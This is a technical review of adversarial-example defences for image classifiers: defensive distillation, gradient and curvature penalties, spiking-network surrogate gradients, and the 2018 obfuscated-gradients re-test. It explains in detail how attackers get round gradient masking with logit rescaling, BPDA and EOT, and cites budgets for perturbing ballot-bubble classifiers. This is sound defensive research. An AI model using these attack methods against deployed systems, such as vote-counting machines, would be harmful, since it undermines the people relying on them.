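At T = 20, defensive distillation changed accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation at T = 100 also reduced FGSM's success rate on MNIST at ε = 0.3 from 88.03% to below 1.5%.

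Distillation made the gradients much smaller. The mean size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. Papernot and colleagues described the reduction as a factor of 10³⁰ and took it as evidence that the network had become smoother. They also reported that JSMA had to alter 13.79% of the input values on MNIST at T = 20, up from 1.55% without distillation. But JSMA depends on the same gradients, so this figure is only an upper limit on how far away the nearest adversarial images were.

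They concluded that the defence would not start an arms race, since it was unclear how an attacker could use knowledge of it.

### Why the gradients vanish

The softmax depends only on the ratios zᵢ/T, so a network trained at T = 100 can reach the same loss as one trained at T = 1 by making every logit 100 times larger, and training pushes it to do so. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, checked this on MNIST. The absolute values of the ten logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100. The logits stay this large when the temperature drops to 1 for deployment.

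Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by 500. During training, the softmax divides this gap by 100, and the scaled gap of 5 gives the runner-up a probability of about 0.007. At T = 1, the gap remains 500, and the probability is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the runner-up's probability as exactly 0 and the correct class's as exactly 1.

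The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In this example, all of these differences are exactly zero. By the chain rule, the input gradient is the sum of the logits' gradients, each multiplied by its corresponding difference. The input gradient is therefore zero even if the logits' gradients are large, so it gives the attacker no direction in which to change the input.

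The signal disappears in two stages as the gap grows, because floating-point numbers are spaced much more closely near 0 than near 1, as *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) explains. The correct class's term is its probability, which is near 1, minus 1, so it rounds to zero once the gap passes about 16. The other classes' terms last longer because they are small numbers that the computer can store directly. The same paper puts their limit at a gap of about 88 in 32-bit arithmetic, while *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives 103. The higher figure applies if the system keeps numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ at reduced precision. In 64-bit arithmetic the limit is 744, so a gap of 500 would still leave a usable gradient. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, and many of the gradients they recorded as below 10⁻⁴⁰ were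 probably exact zeros.

The final step of the procedure rescales the scores. As with the linear classifier, this leaves every label the same, so the same images remain adversarial and the step cannot add any robustness. It does make the slope of the probabilities 100 times as steep at the boundary between two classes. The deployed network resembles the one-variable loss described earlier, flat at the data point and steep a short distance away.

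Two of the original measurements fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, Papernot and colleagues averaged the network's confidence over all test images, counting wrong answers as zero, and got 81.06% at T = 20. Since the network classified 81.39% of the images correctly, its average confidence on those images was about 99.6%. They also tried replacing the teacher's probabilities with fixed soft labels, 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. JSMA then succeeded 86% of the time on MNIST, against less than 1% with distillation. They attributed the difference to the information about similar classes in the teacher's probabilities. The size of the logits is a more likely reason, because these fixed labels at T = 1 require a logit gap of only about 4.5. The results for distillation at T = 1 also support this explanation, because those networks were trained on the teacher's probabilities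 without a raised temperature, and JSMA succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### How Carlini and Wagner restored the signal

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack in July 2016 by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, which restores the probabilities the network used in training. They also simplified JSMA to choose one pixel at a time instead of a pair. On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached its target class for 96.4% of images and changed an average of 36.4 pixels (4.7%). Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. They cautioned that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

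An attacker doesn't need to know the distillation temperature T. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* rescales the logits by the gap between the two highest ones, and adjusts the scale to keep the probabilities from rounding to zero.

Another repair is to define the loss on the logits, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does with the gap between the highest other logit and the target's. The gradient of this gap contains no probability that could round to zero, and scaling up the logits only makes the gradient larger. But using logits is not enough by itself. An early version of JSMA used them and still failed because it gave every class equal importance. It would reject a pixel that raised the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raised the logit of a very unlikely class by 15, even though that class's probability would remain practically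 zero. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant changes along with the relevant ones.

In their longer evaluation, Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with three versions of their attack, which measure a perturbation by the number of pixels changed, its ℓ2 length or its ℓ∞ size. All three succeeded on every image they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For random target classes, the average ℓ2 distance on MNIST rose from 1.76 for ordinary networks to 2.2 for distilled ones, and the average ℓ∞ distance rose from 0.16 to 0.18. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60 and the ℓ∞ distance from 0.013 to 0.023.

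They concluded that distillation added almost no value. For CIFAR-10 this is a little harsh, since the distances to adversarial images nearly doubled, but the ℓ∞ change needed to fool the network, 0.023, is still within the usual budget of 0.031. Temperature does not seem to have contributed to these small gains. They trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relationship between temperature and the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial image (the correlation was −0.05). JSMA in its original form still failed more often as the temperature rose, so a higher temperature weakened that attack without moving adversarial images farther away.

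Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM effective against distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. This failure is weak evidence for the defence, because FGSM reached a random target class only 42% of the time even on their ordinary MNIST network.

Distillation also failed against transfer attacks. Five months before the repaired JSMA, Papernot and colleagues reported in their black-box study that adversarial images from a substitute model evaded it. Carlini and Wagner transferred images from an ordinary network, and made them fool that network more decisively by requiring the target class's logit to lead all others by a margin κ. Nearly all images transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks once κ reached about 20, while transfer to the distilled network required a κ of 40. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep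 Neural Networks*, later broke the defence with several attacks, including one that used full knowledge of the network and succeeded every time.

Changing the scale of the logits has returned as a defence against attackers who can see only the model's scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by a random positive number, so the scores fluctuate and the attacker can't easily tell whether a change to the image helped. The multiplication preserves the order of the classes, so adversarial images still fool the model. It would not affect attacks that use only the predicted label or transfer from another model.

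### The extended version

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that transfer attacks and stronger optimisation attacks both evaded the original defence, and they attributed the success of the optimisation attacks to gradient masking. Their new version still trains a second network on labels derived from the first, but it keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an outlier class for suspicious inputs.

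The first network trains on the ordinary labels. To measure its uncertainty about a training image, the defender runs the network on that image several times with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, and calculates the variance of the logits across runs. Dividing this variance by the largest value for any training image gives a number u between 0 and 1. The second network then trains on labels that assign 1 − αu to the correct class and αu to the outlier class, where α sets the weight given to uncertainty. An extra term in the loss is meant to deal with very small perturbations.

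Papernot and McDaniel tested the design on MNIST with 20 dropout runs and α = 0.9. The defended network classified 97.28% of clean images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and labelled fewer than 1% as outliers. An attack counted as stopped if the network gave the altered image its correct label or called it an outlier. By this measure, the network stopped a large fraction of one-step gradient and JSMA perturbations with an ℓ2 length below 4. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's could still evade it at some settings.

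Transfer attacks from both defended and undefended networks did about as well as direct attacks. They should have done much better if the extension had relied on gradient masking, so this is reasonable evidence that it fixed the original fault. The evidence that it makes networks robust is weaker. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary, and it used MNIST, the dataset on which a defence most easily looks good. The extension also drops the raised temperature that produced the original results and relies partly on detecting attacks.

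### Zero gradients without a defence

A network's softmax can saturate unintentionally during training. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct logit's lead over the others grows, so on an easy task training can keep enlarging the logits long after the network classifies every image correctly. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found such saturation in classifiers that detect whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot.

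Researchers tested whether a dishonest ballot printer could add a faint pattern to an empty bubble so that a machine would count it as a vote. They trained six kinds of model without defences, from a linear SVM to large vision transformers, on images of 40 × 50 pixels. One training set contained 42,679 clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles. A harder set added more than 400,000 artificial images close to the borderline between blank and filled.

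The gradients that standard attacks rely on were often zero. Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that each model classified correctly. For a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, trained on the easy set, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. A small convolutional network had zero gradients on all the filled bubbles and none of the blank ones, and the SVM had no zero gradients. Where every gradient was zero, the model's average confidence rounded to 1.0.

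Mahmood and colleagues traced the cause by computing the last layer by hand for two similar borderline images. The ResNet-20 gave the first image logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8. The wrong class's probability was therefore about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which lies between the two 32-bit limits described above, and it became zero in their calculation. The second image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, so its wrong class had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, which was large enough to leave a gradient. They add that PyTorch, the software they used, performs some calculations on graphics processors at even lower precision by default, which can make zero gradients more common. A random starting point doesn't reliably help, because the gradient can still be zero at later steps.

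To fix this, Mahmood and colleagues used a loss defined on the logits. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein had proposed the difference of logits ratio, which divides the gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the first- and third-highest logits. A ballot classifier has only two classes, so it has no third logit. Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept only the numerator, which makes the loss almost the same as Carlini and Wagner's. They compared it with cross-entropy using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table shows robust accuracy for the ResNet-20.

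| ℓ∞ budget | Easy training set, cross-entropy | Easy training set, logit loss | Harder training set, cross-entropy | Harder training set, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

The cross-entropy results alone show that the attack is failing. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace a blank bubble with a filled one, so no classifier can be robust to it. A larger budget should never raise robust accuracy, but it does here for the network trained on the harder set. When the attack used the logit loss instead, that network had no robustness at any of these budgets.

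The network trained on the easy set had zero gradients for every image, yet the repaired attack found no adversarial images at 4/255 and very few at 16/255. Zero gradients show that an attack needs repair, but the repaired attack may still find no adversarial images close by. This network would still be a poor choice for an election, because its accuracy dropped to 79% on a test set that included borderline marks.

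Printing and scanning the ballots weakened the attacks considerably, but perturbations of 16/255 still worked well against the SVM and one of the transformers. Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe this kind of masking in classifiers without a defence. Carlini and Wagner had already found a milder form in 2016, when they measured very small cross-entropy gradients in ordinary networks.

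## Penalising the input gradient during training

Defensive distillation made gradients small by saturating the softmax, which did little to move adversarial images farther from the originals. A gradient penalty aims for flatness more directly by adding a term to the training loss that grows with the model's sensitivity to its input. Training then has to balance accuracy against low sensitivity.

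### The deep contractive network

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) first tried to clean adversarial images before classifying them. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, to turn adversarial MNIST digits back into the originals. This cut a convolutional network's error from 100% to 2.6% on images whose perturbations were computed for the classifier alone.

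Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and the classifier as one network. The average distortion (a measure of the change per pixel) needed to fool the pair was 0.038, compared with 0.095 for the classifier alone. Denoising autoencoders, which learn to remove random noise, had the same weakness. They suggested that an autoencoder trained without regard to the classification task has blind spots of its own, and concluded that the whole network has to learn to be insensitive to small changes in its input.

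Their deep contractive network borrows a penalty from contractive autoencoders. Ideally, the penalty would be the size of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Gu and Rigazio found this too expensive to compute during training, so they penalised each layer separately:

Σⱼ λⱼ ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖

Here hⱼ is the output of layer j, h₀ is the image, λⱼ sets the strength of the penalty, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. By the chain rule, the full Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so its norm is at most the product of theirs. Making every layer insensitive therefore makes the network insensitive, but the condition is stricter than necessary because it penalises a layer for amplifying a direction even if the next layer discards it. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that the approximation limits what the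 network can learn.

The gains were small, with the average distortion rising by between 8% and 27% across four MNIST networks. For the convolutional network, it rose from 0.095 to 0.106, while the error on clean images rose from 0.9% to 1.2%. Adding random noise to every layer during training was almost as effective. On one network, the noise raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, while the penalty raised it to 0.102. The tests also used an early attack based on the L-BFGS optimiser, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) points out that many stronger attacks have appeared since.

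### Differentiating twice

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the gradient of the loss instead of the Jacobian of the outputs. They trained networks to minimise

L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂²

The second term is the sum of the squared entries of the input gradient, multiplied by a strength λ. Because the loss is a single number, one backward pass gives its whole gradient, and no layer-by-layer approximation is necessary. A training step runs as follows:

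1. Run the network on the image and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards from the loss to the pixels to get the input gradient.
3. Square the entries of this gradient, add them up, and add λ times the sum to the loss.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights and update them.

The last step differentiates a derivative, so it requires second derivatives. Drucker and Le Cun introduced the method in 1992 as "double backpropagation", to help networks generalise. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, the method slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training with FGSM nearly tripled it.

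A network could get around the penalty by enlarging its logits to shrink the gradient, as distillation does. The penalised networks did not end up with such logits, and gave the wrong classes higher probabilities than ordinary networks did. One likely reason is that larger logits increase the gradient, and hence the penalty, on every image the network gets wrong.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, notMNIST (letters in many fonts) and greyscale SVHN (photographed house numbers). They compared the penalty with distillation and with adversarial training on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3. Against FGSM perturbations computed on other models, the penalised networks were the most accurate at large ε, but adversarial training sometimes did slightly better at ε up to 0.3.

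Perturbations computed on a penalised network were far more damaging than those computed on other models, and they fooled that network and all the others about equally well. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best resistance to white-box FGSM, but even this network failed against perturbations computed on a penalised one. These results are evidence against gradient masking, since the penalised network's own gradients were more useful to the attacker than another model's. They also show that the transfer results overstate the penalised network's robustness, because an attacker could train a penalised substitute.

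Ross and Doshi-Velez reported no accuracy figures for iterative attacks. They considered accuracy misleading for these attacks because images altered to fool penalised networks often came to resemble the attacker's target. They asked 11 people to label altered images, all of which had fooled the network being tested. For MNIST digits altered by JSMA, people chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label 16.4% of the time for the penalised network and 2.0% for an ordinary one. For SVHN images altered by an iterative targeted version of FGSM, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%.

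If an attacker redraws a digit as a 7, a classifier that calls it a 7 has not really failed. But more than 80% of the attacked MNIST images did not look like their targets to people. A small, fixed perturbation budget would have kept the original digits recognisable and allowed an ordinary measurement of robust accuracy. The conclusion that the penalty matches or beats adversarial training is also weaker than it sounds, because the adversarial training used only FGSM, which Mądry and colleagues found gives no robustness to PGD at large budgets.

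### What the penalty controls

Taylor's theorem shows what a small gradient can guarantee. If the loss is smooth,

L(x + δ) = L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL(x) + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, taken at some point between x and x + δ. Within a budget ε, the middle term is at most ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖\*. The star marks the dual norm (the absolute sum for ℓ∞, the Euclidean length for ℓ2). The last term depends on curvature. If no eigenvalue of H exceeds ν ≥ 0 anywhere within the budget, an ℓ2 attacker can raise the loss by at most

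L(x + δ) − L(x) ≤ ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖\* + ½νε²

An ℓ∞ attacker who moves all d inputs by ε makes a change of Euclidean length ε√d, so the curvature term becomes ½νdε².

The gradient penalty directly reduces only the first-order term of the bound, which grows in proportion to ε, while the curvature term grows with ε². For an ℓ2 attack, the curvature term is the larger of the two once ε exceeds 2‖∇ₓL‖/ν. Shrinking the gradient without reducing the curvature lowers this threshold.

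Suppose an attacker has to raise the loss by 1 and the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. If the curvature is zero, a gradient of length 1 requires a perturbation of length 1, and a gradient of length 0.1 requires one of length 10. If the curvature is 2, the same gradients require perturbations of length 0.62 and 0.95. Reducing the gradient tenfold then lengthens the required perturbation by only about half, and even with a gradient of zero, a perturbation of length 1 would be enough.

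Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) derived upper and lower limits on this distance in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, assuming that the loss is quadratic near the image. The limits coincide when the gradient lies along the direction of greatest curvature, as in the example. The researchers measured this alignment on CIFAR-10, using a scale on which 1 is perfect and two random directions would score about 0.02. The alignment averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after further training on adversarial images.

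The curvature at an image can be as misleading as the gradient there. For the steep sigmoid loss described earlier, including the second derivative at x = 0 (about 1.8) raises the predicted increase over a step of 0.1 to only 0.01, still far below the actual increase. Networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, are an extreme case. Their logits are linear within each small region and bend only at the borders between regions, so the logits' second derivatives are zero inside each region. A useful penalty therefore has to measure how the gradient changes over some distance.

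### Penalising curvature and departures from linearity

Adversarial training led Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to study curvature. When they trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on adversarial images, the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian fell sharply. At ε = 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, it was 61.0% and 56.9%. FGSM's single step was now almost as effective as PGD's twenty because the gradient barely changed direction between steps.

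To test whether lower curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they trained networks on a curvature penalty with no adversarial images. Their method, CURE, adds a multiple of

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

to the loss. Here z is a vector of length 1 in the direction of an FGSM step, and h is the distance over which the gradient should stay the same. A full curvature penalty would average over all directions, but the loss curves strongly in only a few of them, and the gradient direction is usually close to one of these. The penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack in adversarial training.

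CURE raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, while adversarial training reached 43.7%. Low curvature along a single direction was therefore enough to achieve most of the robustness of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap comes from higher-order effects or from imperfect settings for h and the penalty's strength.

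This finding is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, although the two seem to conflict. A linear loss is dangerous only if it is steep. When curvature is low, the slope at the image is close to the slope nearby, so a small gradient at the image means that the loss rises slowly around it.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, replaced the curvature term with the full error of the linear approximation:

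|L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x)|

If γ is the largest value of this error within the budget, the loss can rise by at most ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖\* + γ. Unlike the quadratic approximation, this inequality holds for any shape of loss, including the sigmoid above. The method searches for a δ that makes the error large, then penalises both the error and the size of δ · ∇ₓL(x). The search can miss the worst δ and covers only training images, so the result does not certify robustness. Qin and colleagues reported robustness that was state of the art at the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with training five times as fast as ordinary adversarial training.

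*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds the same error as a penalty in adversarial training. The penalty is meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against an attack that needs little compute suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates an upper limit on the curvature of a whole network from the properties of its layers. Training can penalise this limit. The limit also yields certified radii, which penalties that only sample the loss near training images do not provide.

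### Comparison with adversarial training

Gradient penalties had not come close to adversarial training on ImageNet until Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tried them on a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier with smooth activation functions. Apart from a rescaling of the pixel values, their objective is

0.8 · L(x, y) + 1.2 · ε‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁

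with ε = 4/255. The penalty is the first-order term of the bound for an ℓ∞ attack. If both weights were 1, the objective would be a linear estimate of the worst-case loss that adversarial training minimises.

They tested the network with AutoAttack, a standard suite by Croce and Hein that combines gradient attacks on different losses with an attack that uses only the model's scores. The table compares their results and CURE's with those of adversarial training. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then robust accuracy.

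| Penalty and network | Data and ℓ∞ budget | Attack | With penalty | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 81.2% / 36.3% | 79.4% / 43.7% |
| CURE, wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 83.1% / 41.4% | 87.3% / 45.8% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | SVHN, 12/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 91.1% / 28.4% | 93% / 33% |
| Gradient norm, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 77.7% / 39.6% | 69.8% / 42.1% |
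| Gradient norm, Swin | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 77.8% / 51.6% | 77.2% / 56.1% |

The penalised networks trail by 2 to 7 points. The CURE figures are probably somewhat too high because they come from PGD alone. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered both networks' robust accuracy by about 7 points.

On ImageNet, the penalty took 63% as much time per batch as adversarial training with three PGD steps, but it was harder to tune and needed an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate. It also failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLU activations, which reached 6.8% robust accuracy, compared with 30.0% when the activation function was smooth.

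Several checks suggest that the ImageNet robustness is real:

- Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network left the penalised one with 63.6% accuracy, while 100-step PGD on its own gradients left 54%. With masked gradients, the transferred perturbations would probably have done better.
- Doubling the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's components raised its success rate by only 0.02 points.
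- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

AutoAttack is not adaptive, but it does include attacks that avoid the cross-entropy gradient, the quantity that the penalty shrinks.

Small gradients alone would not have been enough evidence of robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested an undefended ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, and 10-step PGD failed to fool it on only 0.25% of them. On those images, the absolute entries of the gradient summed to 0.03 on average, compared with 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, so the small gradients on these few probably reflect a saturated softmax, although the researchers present them as part of a general link between small gradients and robustness.

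The remaining gap to adversarial training grew faster than the perturbation budget, much as the second-order bound suggests. It was 0.4 points at ε = 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. The comparison is imperfect because the adversarially trained network was trained at 4/255, and one trained at a smaller budget might have had a larger lead at that budget.

Measurements of the loss surface support the same explanation. At the images, the two networks had the same average gradient length (0.31) and nearly equal curvature (0.79 for the penalised network and 0.75 for the other). The ordinary network's curvature was around a million, so in this case penalising the gradient also reduced the curvature there. But a short distance away in the direction of an attack, the penalised network's curvature rose much more than the other's, and its gradient and loss rose with it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues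 suspect that it had overfitted to clean images, the only points where the penalty applies.

They also trained a network whose gradients only had to point in a particular direction, with no penalty on their size. For likely classes, they trained the gradient of the class's logit to match a map of the edges in the image. The network reached 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. A variant that matched only the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel to the edges gave no robustness. Its gradients looked right but switched sign rapidly between neighbouring pixels.

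### Surrogate gradients in spiking networks

Spiking neural networks imitate the all-or-nothing pulses of biological neurons. Each neuron accumulates input in a membrane potential and sends a spike when the potential passes a threshold. The output jumps from 0 to 1, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. To train such a network, designers replace this derivative with a *surrogate gradient* in the backward pass, and attackers can use the same replacement. One common choice is a triangular function that peaks at the threshold and falls to zero at a distance γ on either side.

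Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, wanted to reduce the input gradient without double backpropagation, which they consider impractical for large spiking networks. They penalise the share of neurons whose potentials lie within γ of the threshold, where the surrogate gradient is not zero. If the potentials in a channel follow a normal distribution with mean μ, measured from the threshold, and standard deviation σ, this share is

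Ω = Φ((μ + γ)/σ) − Φ((μ − γ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The penalty averages Ω over layers, channels and time steps.

This could produce real robustness, because a neuron far from its threshold needs a larger change in input before it starts or stops firing. It could also produce masking, because it removes the signal that an attacker's backward pass relies on. Jiang and colleagues found that σ grew during training, which is a reason for caution. Multiplying all the potentials by a constant would also move many of them out of the window, but it would magnify the effect of a perturbation by the same factor.

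On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, their network classified 91.6% of clean images correctly and 20.6% under seven-step PGD. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 8.6%. Their network's accuracy fell to 16.9% when the same attack started from the unaltered image instead of a random point, so seven steps from one random start had not found the worst perturbations. When they combined the penalty with adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose to 33.4%.

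They applied a five-item checklist for masking and reported that the network passed every item:

1. Iterative attacks beat single-step ones.
2. White-box attacks beat transfer attacks.
3. Larger budgets make attacks stronger.
4. Attacks with an unlimited budget succeed almost every time.
5. Random sampling does not find adversarial inputs that gradient attacks miss.

The results clearly support the first three items. On the fourth, accuracy fell only to 10%, the level of random guessing on CIFAR-10, whereas an untargeted attacker who can replace the whole image should bring it close to zero. On the fifth, they argued from the success of the gradient attacks and did not report a separate search by random sampling.

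Jiang and colleagues also ran a second version of their attacks, which is a better test for masking because it works backwards through the neurons' average firing rates instead of using the triangular window. Under this version of PGD, accuracy was 27.2% with the penalty and 3.4% without it, so the improvement does not come entirely from the penalty pushing neurons out of the window. But they did not use AutoAttack or report an attack with a wider surrogate window than the one used in training, which would give a signal for neurons that the penalty had pushed out of range.

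## The 2018 re-test that identified obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-tested nine defences that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had accepted for 2018. It is the source of the checklist that Jiang and colleagues applied to their spiking networks. By 2018, iterative attacks such as PGD were a standard test, and several new designs appeared to withstand them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and they defeated six of these completely and one partly.

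### Which defences, and under what rules

Athalye and colleagues re-tested all the papers accepted at one conference in a single year that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two papers with provable guarantees and the ensemble adversarial training of Tramèr and colleagues, which claimed robustness only to black-box attacks. They included a method for detecting adversarial images that Ma and co-workers had not intended as a defence but argued was hard to evade. Because the study covered a full year of such papers rather than picking weak ones, its failure rate is a fair measure of how reliable these claims were at the time.

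Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence under the threat model in its own paper, with the same norm and budget. A larger budget would have made success easy without disproving the original claim. If a defence made random choices, the attacker knew their probabilities but not their outcomes. Where a paper reported results on MNIST and a larger dataset, the re-test used only the larger one. On ImageNet, the attacks had to make the classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong class to each of 1,000 random images. The attacks ran until they converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

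### Three types of obfuscated gradients

A gradient is *shattered* when it does not exist or is incorrect. Rounding, for example, shatters gradients because its output is constant except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero or undefined. Numerical errors can also shatter gradients, as in distilled networks when the probabilities round to exactly 0 and 1.

*Stochastic gradients* differ from one run to the next because the defence randomly alters the image or the network. A gradient from a single run is correct only for that run's alterations, and the defence applies new random ones when the classifier receives the attacked image.

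*Vanishing and exploding gradients* arise in very long computations, such as a loop that adjusts the image many times before classification, because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Over 100 steps, halving the gradient at each step shrinks it by a factor of about 10³⁰, and doubling it each time enlarges it by the same factor.

### Three ways to recover a useful gradient

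For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended classifier exactly as it is to get its output. When working backwards to compute the gradient, they replace the layer that causes the problem with a smooth function that gives similar results. Many defences pass the image through a preprocessor g that changes it only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x. The simplest replacement for g is then the identity function, which has a derivative of 1:

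∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

In other words, the attacker preprocesses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to change the original image.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, so the classifier receives 0.3 for a pixel of 0.34. The derivative of the rounding step is zero there, because a pixel of 0.341 also rounds to 0.3. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) uses the classifier's slope at 0.3 instead. If the loss rises with the pixel's value there, the attack raises the pixel a little at each step. Once the pixel passes 0.35, the classifier receives 0.4 and the loss changes.

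The attacker should use the smooth replacement only on the backward pass. An attacker who also uses it on the forward pass is attacking a different classifier, and the perturbation may not work on the real one. When Athalye and colleagues did this, the attack had no effect on PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong.

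For stochastic gradients, the attacker averages over the defence's random choices. Athalye and other co-workers had introduced this method, *expectation over transformation* (EOT), in 2017. If the defence applies a random transformation t to the image, the attack targets the classifier's average output:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

At each step, the attacker runs the classifier k times with new random choices and averages the k gradients. Suppose one entry of the gradient has a true mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 across runs. A single run then often gives that entry the wrong sign. Averaging 10 runs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.95, and averaging 100 runs reduces it to 0.3.

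When gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can change variables, which Athalye and colleagues call *reparameterisation*. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs pass through the loop g unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The defended classifier's output f(g(h(z))) then equals f(h(z)). The attacker can therefore search for a z that gives a wrong label and keeps h(z) close to the original image, without differentiating through the loop.

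In the study, reparameterisation worked only against an idealised version of Defense-GAN. The real defence slightly alters images it should leave unchanged, which was enough to undo the perturbations. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA against the real version, with partial success. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend.

### The results

The table shows each model's accuracy under the new attacks. Four of the papers also proposed combining their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone.

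| Defence | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
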